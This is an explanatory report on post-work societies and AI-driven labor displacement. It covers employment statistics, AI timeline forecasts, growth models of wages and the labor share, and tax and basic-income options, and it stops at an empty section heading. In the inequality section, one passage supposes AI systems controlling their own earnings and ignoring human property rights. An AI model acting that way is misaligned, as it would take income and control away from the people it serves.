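# Can a Society Function When Most People Do No Paid Work? Models, Precedents and Open Questions

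## What a society without most paid work means

In a post-work society, most adults do no paid work because machines do most of the work of production. The idea has a long history in political theory, futurology and science fiction. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more compelling, because earlier machines mostly replaced physical labor, while current AI systems also write, calculate and plan. The end point would be labor-replacing AI, which together with robots could do nearly all the work of production, making human workers optional. No country has yet reached that point.

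Paid work here means work done for wages, a salary or self-employed earnings. It excludes raising one's own children, nursing a parent, studying and volunteering, though every society needs these activities. A society in which most people do no paid work therefore need not be idle.

### Who already does no paid work

The unemployment rate is a poor guide to this subject because it leaves out most people without jobs. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a monthly survey of about 60,000 households to sort civilians aged 16 and over into three groups. People count as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business. They count as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and either had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks or were waiting to be recalled from a layoff.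 Everyone else is outside the labor force.

The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the employed and unemployed together. The employment rate is the employed as a share of everyone. When a jobless person stops looking for work, the unemployment rate falls and the employment rate does not change.

| Americans aged 16 and over, October 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163.6 million | 59.3% |
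| Unemployed | 7.1 million | 2.6% |
| Outside the labor force, want a job | 6.0 million | 2.2% |
| Outside the labor force, do not want a job | 99.0 million | 35.9% |

About 112 million Americans aged 16 or over have no paid work, and only about one in sixteen of them is officially unemployed. Most of the others are retired, studying, caring for someone or too ill to work. These figures exclude children under 16. When children are included, slightly fewer than half of the country's roughly 340 million people do paid work today, yet the United States is not generally considered a post-work society.

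Being without paid work is ordinary today because it happens mostly when people are young or old. The employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 was 80.7% in November, according to the economist Guy Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). Most people without paid work have worked, will work, or share a household with someone who does. For most people aged 16 and over to be without paid work, the overall employment rate would have to fall below 50%, which at October's population means about 26 million fewer people in jobs.

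In November, the US unemployment rate slipped to 4.0% although payrolls shrank by 6,000, because about 178,000 people left the labor force, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. One month is weak evidence of a trend. The bureau regards a monthly change in employment as statistically significant in this survey only above about 650,000, and Berger thinks the labor force is probably not shrinking yet. But the effect matters for forecasts, because a country could lose half its jobs and still have an unemployment rate that seemed healthy once people had given up looking for work.

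### Three ways of working less

If production needs less human work, paid work could shrink in three ways. Everyone might keep a job but work far fewer hours. A minority might work about as much as people do now while the rest have no job. Or production might need almost no human work, leaving hardly any to share.

In *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok compared mass joblessness with shorter hours. Suppose 100 people each work five days a week, and AI cuts the total work from 500 days to 300. Sixty people could work five days each while forty do nothing, or all 100 could work three days each. The total work is the same, but a 40% unemployment rate sounds like a catastrophe and a three-day week sounds wonderful. Tabarrok argues that the difference lies in how the work is distributed, and that governments have more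 control over this than over what AI does to work. They could declare an "AI dividend" and create more holidays.

The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only hours, not income. A worker who goes from five days to three keeps the same weekly income only if hourly pay rises by two-thirds. That could happen if AI makes each remaining hour more productive. If AI can instead do the same work by itself, competition will push hourly pay down, and everyone working three days will become poorer. In the society of sixty workers and forty idle people, the sixty may keep their pay, but the forty need income from another source, and the sixty or the owners of the machines must accept providing it.

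Days of work are also not interchangeable. If the remaining 300 days require surgeons and electricians, the hundred people cannot simply take turns. Tabarrok grants that AI could leave some people unemployable, but he finds this harder to defend than the claim that AI will make many people more productive, including many with fewer skills.

The two societies would also look different in official statistics. If every American worker cut their hours by 40%, the employment rate would stay at 59.3% and the average private-sector week would drop from 34.4 hours to under 21. If 40% of workers lost their jobs instead and the rest kept their current hours, the employment rate would fall to about 36% and the average week would not change.

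Employers have shown little sign of choosing a shorter week on their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who used AI to cut an eight-hour job to two hours and concluded, "now I can get 20 hours of work". Other executives told Lichtenberg much the same. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits what happened to working hours over the past half century.

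Tabarrok's exchange of jobs for hours also stops working when almost no work remains. If the 500 days fall by 98%, the hundred people share ten days, which is less than an hour a week each. No one could live on such a job unless the hourly pay were extraordinary, and it would take too little time to give anyone's week a structure.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The best-known forecast of a society with little work is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, published in 1930 by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher, and people could share the little work that remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He was uneasy about what they would do with their free time.

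Keynes's income forecast has held up. Stella (2026) calculates that US output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, a blog essay that draws on a paper now under review. Working hours have not fallen as far as Keynes predicted. They had already been falling for decades when he wrote, and Tabarrok puts the decline since 1870 at about 40%, from nearly 3,000 hours a year per worker to about 1,800. Because childhood, retirement and lifespans also grew longer, the share of a lifetime that an American spends working fell from about 30% to 10%, without a matching rise in unemployment.

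But the working week stopped shrinking early. Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024) summarizes the economist Robert Whaples's history of the week, which fell from more than 70 hours to the 40 that followed from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 and has changed little since. Stella finds that hours worked in American business per head of population were 10% higher in 2024 than in 1973, although an hour of work now produces two and a half times as much. Sixteen hours of work today produce what forty did in 1973, so a week close to the one Keynes predicted would now match that year's weekly output per worker.

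One explanation for the missing leisure is that people preferred more goods to more time. Stella's is that much of the gain in output never reached ordinary workers. Excluding housing, an hour's pay for workers who are not managers or supervisors buys only 19% more than it did in 1973, so a worker content with the 1973 standard of living would still have to work 34 hours a week to earn it. Stella concedes that part of the gap between pay and output comes from mismatches in prices, benefits and measures. Even so, such slow pay growth makes it hard to explain the forty-hour week purely by workers' preferences.

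Tabarrok takes the long decline in working hours as proof that a society can absorb a huge increase in leisure. The decline is good evidence about gradual change but weaker evidence about labor-replacing AI. It took a century and a half, and for most of that time machines still needed people to work beside them, so an hour's work became more valuable. Workers could afford to work less because each hour paid more. If machines no longer need people, hourly pay may stop rising as hours fall.

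### What a society has to keep going

According to Stella, a wage acts as a price, serves as a "ticket" to a share of what the economy makes, and gives people a place in the world. A society that pays few wages must do these things by other means, and it must also run a state and bring up children. That gives five tests of whether it functions: production, distribution, government, daily life and succession.

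Any society needs a continuing supply of food, power, medicine and repairs. Employers learn from wages what an hour of someone's time costs, and workers learn which work others want done. If only a minority works, the society still has to persuade enough people to become nurses and electricians while their neighbors live without a job. A society where almost no one works depends on machines and on someone being able to notice when they go wrong.

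Distribution means giving people without wages a reliable income. Pensions and benefits already support many millions of them, but Stella estimates that 68 cents of every American tax dollar come from pay for work, so other people's wages mostly fund these benefits. A collapse in paid work would therefore take away both many people's income and the main source of money for replacing it. The main figure to track is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work.

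A society passes the test of government if the state remains stable and answers to its people. States now need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and staff, which gives citizens power beyond their votes. Sharing the remaining work widely would preserve some of that power. If machines do nearly everything, the people who control them may not need anyone else's cooperation.

Keynes worried about how people would live day to day without work. People need structure, social standing and company, and a job provides all three without anyone having to arrange them. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called such benefits the latent functions of work. Lichtenberg reports two opposed views of how much their loss would matter. The economist Dambisa Moyo points to countries where many young men already have nothing to do, and sees little sign that they use the time well. Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge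 institute on technology and humanity, warns of a "presentist fallacy", the assumption that today's jobs are the best benchmark for meaningful activity. He notes that most of those jobs have existed for only a few decades.

Succession is the hardest of the five tests to observe because it takes a generation, so a community might pass the other four for twenty years and fail this one without anybody noticing. Children have to learn what they will need as adults, and at present the prospect of a job gives them much of their reason to study and determines much of what they study. Without that prospect, a society would still need people who can vote sensibly, bring up children, judge what the machines are doing and take over if the machines fail.

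### How close the scenario is

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so a society without most paid work is only a forecast. Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do most work and how that would affect jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, forecasts that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 10, 2026). The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its largest single piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

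A panel of AI experts and forecasters gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and that of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

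Definitions explain little of the gap, since the institute set a somewhat lower bar for performance than Lifland and colleagues did and still got a date two decades later. Timing explains more, because the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, months before METR's estimate. Its experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. The panel's dates look late on that evidence, but the earlier dates rely on one estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

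Both groups were forecasting what AI will be able to do, not how many people will have jobs. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's fellow blogger and also an economist at George Mason, said that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", though it will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a larger survey published as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

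The economists in that survey answered between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, they expected that even in this scenario the share of Americans in the labor force would fall only to 55% by 2050, from about 62% now. They attributed roughly half of the decline, about 10 million jobs, to AI, and expected unemployment of only about 6%. If 55% participation and 6% unemployment held in the same year, about 52 of every 100 Americans aged 16 and over would have paid work. The economists were very uncertain about participation. Their 80% range was 45.5% to 61%, and at the low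 end most American adults would be outside the labor force.

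## Economic models of production and wages

The economists in that survey held different beliefs about AI's economic effects. Growth models express such beliefs as equations for how much an economy produces from its workers, machines and other resources, and how much each of these earns, so a reader can see which results follow from each assumption.

In most models of labor-replacing AI, output grows enormously while labor's share of income falls toward zero. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a Forethought essay by the economist Philip Trammell, cites several papers with this result and explains the intuition with an analogy. The world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians, and likewise, if machines could do everything people can and outnumbered them, the machines' owners would collect most of the income. Trammell considers this argument hasty because people may want some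 things only from other people.

Labor's share of income can fall without wages falling, because a worker's wage can stay the same while the rest of the economy grows.

### Work that growth depends on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, derives the collapse of the labor share from two premises. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that computers, controlling machinery where necessary, can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute (the hardware and running time that AI systems use). The second is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

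The first premise of Restrepo's model is that enough compute can make up for whatever an AI lacks, though replacing a particular worker might take so much compute that hiring a person makes more sense. Restrepo applies this premise even to therapy and medicine, where patients may value a human presence. He asks the reader to imagine an AI with the skills of the world's best therapists, available at any hour and never tired, and doubts that many people would insist on a human instead.

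He then divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding the economy back or becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests that this category includes crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging and perhaps academic economics. Which work falls into each category depends on what people want in the future.

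In the long run, AI takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. It holds that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best, which suggests that people should always have some essential work of their own. Restrepo replies that if people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded. The shortage would grow until it became worthwhile to move compute into that work too, though people could continue to do it alongside AI.

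### How compute sets the wage

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a worker's contribution can be measured by the compute needed to replace it. Suppose replacing an hour of nursing takes 20 units of compute and replacing an hour of driving takes 5. A nurse who works for an hour then frees 20 units for use elsewhere, so someone who can do both jobs contributes more by nursing.

Adding up everyone's work in these units gives Restrepo's formula for output, here in the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work:

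Output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the stock of compute, H is all human work measured in units of compute, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that only people do would add another term, which is always smaller than the value of the compute that could replace that work.

Restrepo's formula adds the output of compute to the output of workers, so more compute raises total output but leaves each worker's contribution unchanged. Older models multiply machines and labor, so more machines make each worker more productive. If output were proportional to the square root of compute times labor, for example, doubling compute alone would raise both output and hourly pay by 41%. That is roughly how machines have made workers richer since the Industrial Revolution.

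Competition then sets the wage. If a unit of compute yields $2 of output, an hour of nursing is worth $40. A hospital would not pay $45, because it could do the same work with $40 of compute. If it offered $35, another employer could offer more and still save money. The wage settles at $40, the value of the compute that could replace the worker. People doing supplementary work that no one has automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, or employers would automate their jobs.

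### The labor share after five doublings

Suppose an economy's compute is initially worth as much as all its human labor, so that each earns half of national income. The stock of compute then doubles five times, while the number of workers and the compute needed to replace each one stay the same.

| Doublings of compute | Income from compute | Income from labor | Total output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
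| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 33 | 3% |

Output grows more than sixteenfold and the labor share falls to 1/33, but no one's wage falls. Workers receive none of the growth unless they own compute or receive some of its income another way.

Everyone in this example still has a job. The model takes the supply of labor as given, so it explains wages but not how many people would choose to work. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) model that choice in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. People weigh pay against free time, and the more income they have from other sources, the higher the wage must be to make a job worthwhile. If everyone in the example owned an equal share of the compute, quitting would at first cost a person half their income, but only 3% after five doublings. Many people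 would probably quit. If a few people owned all the compute, the rest would have to keep working for the same wage as before.

It is very uncertain how far away the example's starting point is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations per second, though he uses 10^15 as the lower figure elsewhere, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. At 10^15 to 10^18 calculations per brain, eight billion people have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers, so compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them. But the model depends on the compute needed to do people's jobs, which may be much less than the compute needed to match their brains. If AI could do the work with a thousandth of a brain's calculations, ten fewer doublings would be needed.

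Wages can also grow if compute is used for science as well as production. In Restrepo's extended model, the level of technology multiplies the contributions of both compute and human labor to output, so a production worker's wage rises with knowledge even though the labor share still goes to zero. If compute grows by 10% a year and the parameter for how quickly new ideas get harder to find is 2, output grows by 15% a year and the wage by 5%. Workers would then get richer quickly by historical standards, but they would keep falling further behind the owners of compute.

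More AI can raise wages while lowering labor's share of income, well before AI can do everything. In a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), this happens when the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is between 1 and a higher threshold. This elasticity measures how readily employers replace one with the other when their relative cost changes. When it is above 1, more AI lowers the labor share, and when it is above the higher threshold, more AI lowers wages too.

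### Why average pay need not fall

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot reduce workers' total earnings. Suppose 1% of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before AGI. They would earn the old wages. The rest of the economy would lose their current contribution, which equals their current wages in a competitive market. If the old wages were higher, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as efficiently as possible, so the move cannot raise output, and current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

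The proof covers only total wages, so people with some skills can lose a great deal while others gain. Its baseline is also an economy with no compute. Today's workers already use computers and other machinery, and a group that moved to the zone would have to take its share of that equipment along. Once AI can put the same equipment to better use, that share becomes more expensive, and the guarantee no longer holds for wages alone.

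The proof also doesn't rule out wages rising to a peak and then falling. Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate such a path in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive and encouraging investment, and lowers them by displacing workers from tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, AI reaches it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. In the baseline scenario, full automation takes 20 years, and wages rise until they collapse shortly before the end of that period. In a faster scenario, it takes five years and wages start to collapse in the third, according to Korinek's summary of the simulations in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

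In Restrepo's model, the path of automation depends on what is scarce. If AI systems can already do a job but compute is scarce, companies automate gradually, total wages rise, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and each new capability spreads at once, pay can drop suddenly for people whose last remaining task AI learns to do, while those whose work it cannot yet do earn a temporary premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees a similar premium in the building trades. Workers who build data centers earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than workers on other construction projects. Their premium comes from the AI construction boom, though, so it is only indirect evidence for the model.

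### Scarce land, energy and materials

In Restrepo's basic model, compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The guarantee about total wages weakens if production also needs land, energy or minerals, because people in the zone without AGI would then have to compete with the AI economy for them.

The example above can be extended to include a fixed stock of land and energy that always earns a fifth of national income. If compute again starts equal to labor and doubles five times, output grows about ninefold instead of sixteenfold, and the wage falls by 43%. Each worker still saves as much compute as before, but an extra unit of compute adds less output because there is far more compute for the same land. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources such as minerals can eventually stop growth altogether and cause wages to collapse.

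Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help people find more energy and make better use of land. Even if it is not, he adds, total income from everything except compute would still rise, because rents on land and other scarce resources would more than make up for lower wages. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. But people own land far less equally than they own their labor. A tenant without land or shares would earn less and pay more for the land and energy used to produce what they buy, so average income could rise while many people became poorer.

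Korinek and Juelfs ask what happens if wages fall below the cost of subsistence. They call labor "economically redundant" when a machine can do any job for less than a person needs to subsist, and they calculate how soon that might happen. If automating the most expensive job to automate costs $1 billion per worker today, subsistence costs $1,000, and the cost of the machines halves every two years, labor becomes redundant after about 40 years. People can still live on their pay if AI makes food and housing cheaper as quickly as it cuts wages. But Korinek and Juelfs expect wages to fall faster than living costs if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into goods.

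Wages could fall below subsistence even if human work remained essential. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to switch on the machines every morning. Production would stop without that worker, but a second worker would add almost nothing, so with many people looking for work the wage would fall below subsistence. Comparative advantage implies that people will always have something to trade, but not that they will earn enough to live on.

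### Does the economy need human customers?

Many people doubt that an economy could keep growing if most of its workers lost their wages, since those workers are also the customers. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published a fictional memo, dated June 2028, that describes how this might happen. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, and the machines that replace them spend nothing on discretionary goods, so companies' profits shrink and they automate further. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, the labor share falls from 56% to 46% in four years, and commentators coin the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

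Citrini labeled the memo a scenario, not a prediction, but investors took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The trading firm Citadel Securities dismissed the memo as ignorant of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026).

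Korinek and Juelfs had already called the underlying idea a fallacy. They agree that someone or something must buy all that an economy produces, but say that demand does not have to come from people. An economy could use everything it makes for investment, with machines producing more machines. They add that people can get money to spend from dividends, land, government benefits or other sources besides wages. The income in ghost GDP goes to the owners of compute, who can spend it, invest it or pay some of it in taxes.

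This reply is convincing about where an economy can end up, and it is bleaker than Citrini's scenario. If companies depended on ordinary customers, mass poverty would hurt the owners of machines too, giving them a reason to prevent it. In the economy that Korinek and Juelfs describe, output can keep growing while most people can buy very little of it.

The reply works less well for the transition. Korinek and Juelfs accept that the economy would have to shift production, for example from growing food to running server farms. In the meantime, businesses that serve households could fail, and people could default on mortgages they took out when they had office salaries, which is a central part of Citrini's story. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each company keeps all the savings from replacing its own workers but bears only a small part of the cost when those workers stop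 spending, so companies automate more than is good for them as a group. Letting wages adjust or having owners spend their extra income reduces the problem, but neither removes it, and more productive AI makes it worse.

Governments could also replace the lost spending. Commenters on a LessWrong post that quoted *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* objected that the Federal Reserve could create money and give it to households. Others answered that the Fed might not act in time, and that as the labor share shrank, the government would have to raise taxes on capital to support the payments. This kind of slump depends on what governments do, so Citrini's scenario describes a plausible crisis on the way to an economy without much human labor, but gives little reason to think that such an economy could not work.

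### What paid work might remain

Past waves of automation did not end paid work, because new jobs appeared. Korinek and Juelfs cite a finding by the economist David Autor and colleagues that 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. In a growth model, such new work can support wages indefinitely if people automate a constant fraction of their tasks each year and labor remains essential for the rest.

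Labor-replacing AI would remove that condition. When earlier machines took over old tasks, employers still needed people for new ones, but an AI that can do any work could do the new tasks too. Autor's finding is therefore good evidence about automation so far but weak evidence about AGI. Korinek and Juelfs add that no physical or economic law requires the pattern to continue. They do not predict that jobs will run out, since employers can always find something for people to do if wages fall far enough. The question is whether the new jobs would pay a living wage.

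In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a paper in which Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks, which left fewer, more specialized and better-paid jobs. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, so more people could do the job and the pay fell. Autor and Thompson also consider a break with the past, in which AI makes human expertise worthless and people need new ways to distribute income and keep society stable.

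The jobs most likely to survive are those in which customers want a person to do the work. Korinek and Juelfs call them "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs will last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine does the job better, and have enough income to pay for one. That preference may be hard to sustain if, say, artificial judges turn out to be fairer and more accurate than human ones.

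The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defined the "relational sector" as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having been involved. Imas argues that when machines make ordinary goods cheap, people spend more on teachers, nurses, therapists, performers and craftspeople. He compares this to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and their spending and jobs moved elsewhere. He cites research that attributes more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

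He and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They varied whether the description mentioned AI and how many copies existed. Being the only copy made a human-made print 44% more valuable, but an AI-generated one only 21% more. This suggests that AI involvement makes an object seem less exclusive. The experiment did not test whether patients would pay extra for a human nurse, which matters much more for jobs because far more people work in care than in art.

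Imas estimates that relational work employs nearly 50 million Americans. If those were the only jobs left, about 18% of Americans aged 16 and over would have paid work. For half of that age group to have paid work, the sector would have to nearly triple in size. Imas expects it to grow, but he does not claim that the labor share will hold up, and he is more worried about poorer countries that rely on producing standard goods for rich ones.

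Restrepo's first premise may also not hold in the relational sector. A therapist's wage has a ceiling if enough compute can make up for the lack of a human, but not if customers want a human presence itself, which no amount of compute can provide. In that case, if people also kept spending a steady share of their growing incomes on such services, the labor share would not go to zero.

Trammell doubts that they would. In a comment on Imas's essay, he wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on such services since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. He attributes this to inventors continually creating new things to buy. AI would invent new products faster than ever, and spending might again go to those instead. Rich people's spending today is therefore a poor guide to future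 spending, because they are choosing among today's goods. Imas replies in the essay that machine-made shirts replaced tailored ones when most households had little money, and that preferences may change once everyone can easily afford the basics.

The disagreement matters most for workers who own no assets. Relational jobs can support them only if their customers have money, and once labor's share of income is small, most of that money has to come from owning compute. People can afford to hire one another if that ownership is widespread, but if it is concentrated, a waiter or a tutor depends on what a few owners want to buy.

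## Economic models of taxes, transfers and ownership

If nearly all of a country's income goes to the owners of machines, people without assets will need a share of it that does not depend on having a job. A state can tax the owners and pay out the money, or it can make everyone an owner. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of income-earning assets.

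Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare both with taxes on robots, AI use, land, energy and consumption. Their model tracks what share of income goes to each input to production and how evenly people own that input, but it does not forecast amounts.

### Why inequality rises with capital's share

Labor is spread fairly evenly because each person can supply only their own. Capital is more concentrated because one person can own any amount of it and families can pass it on. AI services are more concentrated still, because training the best models costs so much that a handful of companies control the market.

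Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. A Gini of 0.75 is what would result if a quarter of the population divided everything equally and the rest had nothing.

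Income is more equal than wealth today because most income is pay for work. As capital's share of income rises, the distribution of income comes to resemble that of capital, even if nobody's holdings change. If all income came from capital and were as unequal as wealth is now, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to 0.75.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argues that the rich pull ahead by accumulating capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel reply that this widens income gaps only if capital and labor are gross substitutes, meaning that capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful. They think the reverse has held so far, because new machines needed workers, but that advanced AI will make Piketty right about the future. *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, adds that inequality can grow without limit only if people remain the main owners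 of capital, everyone respects their property however much they own, and governments do little to redistribute it.

### What becomes scarce

In the model, production needs equipment, such as factories, robots and compute, and instructions for using it. People or AI can supply the instructions, but nobody can produce anything without the equipment. Whatever is scarce earns most of the income.

If AI remains a tool that people have to operate, human thinking stays scarce. The share of income that goes to AI rises for a while, then falls toward zero as AI becomes plentiful, and inequality returns to roughly its earlier level. If AI takes over some essential tasks but not others, workers move into the remaining tasks, where labor is scarce and well paid. Output grows much more than in the first case and inequality lasts longer, but labor's share of income eventually stabilizes. In neither case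 do people need a permanent replacement for wages.

Labor-replacing AI changes the result because companies can copy software onto any hardware, so instructions become abundant and hardware limits growth. The income share of hardware approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero. Inequality may temporarily exceed its long-run level, because the owners of AI software could earn a great deal before hardware becomes the bottleneck.

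Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems control their own earnings. Inequality among people might then fall, but only because a growing share of the world's income would go to AI systems instead of people. If AI systems ignored human property rights altogether, taxes and funds would make no difference, and the policy comparison excludes that case.

The distinction between software and equipment helps to show who will get rich. Matt Bruenig, an American writer on the welfare state, doubts that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI will capture a huge share of national income, because customers of one service can switch among 650 models, many of them free to run (Bruenig 2026, *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*). The economic model supports him, since the owners of software lose out in the long run. But it gives no reason to expect the income to spread widely,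 because cheap software makes the machines that run it more valuable, and few people own those machines.

### Which taxes keep up with the income

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, which process text in small units called tokens. In the short run it could reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital, because AI ownership is so concentrated. In the long run, the tax loses its effect as software's share of income shrinks. Growiec and colleagues rate it the least effective of the policies they compare.

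A tax on robots or compute lasts longer because the model counts both as capital. But a tax on robots alone would miss data centers and require officials to decide which machines are robots. A tax on all capital income avoids that problem.

In "Plan A", the AI Futures Project proposes that countries cap the total production of robots and compute, auction production permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. In the model, this works like a capital tax that pays for a basic income. It is harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because a company must buy a permit before it can build, and harder still if governments confine AI industry to closely monitored zones.

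Land cannot move abroad and energy use is easy to measure, so both are attractive to tax, but the tax base is small. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, a share that has been fairly flat. If income were $100,000 per person, a tax that took all income from natural resources would fund a payment of less than $5,000 per person a year.

A consumption tax at a constant rate does not reduce the reward for saving. If an investment returns 10%, someone who saves $100 this year can buy 10% more next year, with or without the tax. A 40% tax on the return would cut that gain to 6%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, conclude that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labor. These taxes usually weigh more heavily on poorer people, who spend a larger share of what they have, but paying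 out the proceeds equally would more than offset this.

That solution may be temporary, because in an economy where machines mostly make more machines, people consume only a small part of output. If output were $100,000 a head and $90,000 of it went to investment, even a tax that took half of household spending would raise only $5,000 a head. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

### What a tax on capital could pay

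In a country with an income of $100,000 per person, 90% of it from capital, a 40% tax on capital income would fund a payment of $36,000 a year to every person, including children. A family of four would receive $144,000. If foreigners owned half of the capital and the country could not tax them, the payment would fall to $18,000 per person.

| Capital's share of income | Capital the state can tax | Tax rate | Yearly payment per person |
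|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 40% | $16,000 |
| 90% | All | 40% | $36,000 |
| 90% | Half | 40% | $18,000 |
| 90% | Half | 80% | $36,000 |
| 90% | A tenth | 40% | $3,600 |

The same tax rate on capital income raises more than twice as much when capital earns 90% of all income as when it earns 40%. But taxes on wages, now the main source of revenue, would bring in much less. If the capital tax also had to cover schools, hospitals, police and other public services, and these cost $20,000 per person, only $16,000 of the $36,000 it raises per person would be left.

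The tax that funds an equal payment narrows the gaps between people's incomes, while the payment itself leaves them unchanged. If all income came from capital and a 40% tax on it funded equal payments to everyone, each person's income would move 40% closer to the average. A Gini coefficient of 0.75 would fall to 0.45, close to the current figure for American incomes before redistribution, and one of 0.9 would fall to 0.54.

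If average income grew by 10% a year, a payment fixed at $36,000 would fall from 36% of the average to 14% in ten years. Growiec and colleagues therefore want governments to tie the payment to capital income, and they expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. Trials have generally found that basic incomes reduce work only a little, but no country has yet adopted one permanently.

### The case for ownership

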